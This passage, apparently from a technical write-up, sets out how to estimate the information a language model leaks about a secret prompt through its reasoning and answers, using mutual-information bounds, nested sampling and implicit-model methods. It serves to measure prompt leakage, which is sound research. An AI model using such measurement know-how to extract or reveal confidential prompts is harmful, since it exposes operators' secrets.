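I(S;R,Y) = I(S;Y) + I(S;R|Y) ≥ I(S;Y)

With a full list of secrets, computing this upper limit requires no sampling of hidden reasoning. But the limit can be far above the true leak. For example, if a model quotes its secret prompt while reasoning and then gives an answer that doesn't depend on the prompt, the limit equals the whole prior entropy even though the true leak is zero.

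The last row of the table shows an easy mistake. If the experimenter puts the recorded reasoning before the answer and scores only the answer under each secret, the result is I(S;Y|R), the information the answer adds for someone who has already read the reasoning. In this example that is zero, although a customer who sees only the answer learns 0.42 bits.

The experimenter can sample the reasoning without adding another level of nesting to p(y), by drawing a new prompt with one line of reasoning each time and treating the pair as a single sample. This works because the average over reasoning sits directly inside the average over prompts. Rainforth and colleagues show that each further level of nesting slows convergence only if something nonlinear, such as a logarithm, separates the averages. The numerator still needs many lines of reasoning under the true prompt.

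All of this requires access to the reasoning and its probabilities. If a provider returns only finished answers, the experimenter can sample from the model but can't compute its likelihood. *A Scalable Gradient-Free Method for Bayesian Experimental Design with Implicit Models* (Zhang, Bi and Zhang, 2021) calls this kind of model an implicit model. For short answers, the experimenter can run each secret prompt many times and count how often each reply appears. For paragraphs, they have to train a critic or use a guesser's lower bound, and they lose the main advantage of using a language model as the source.
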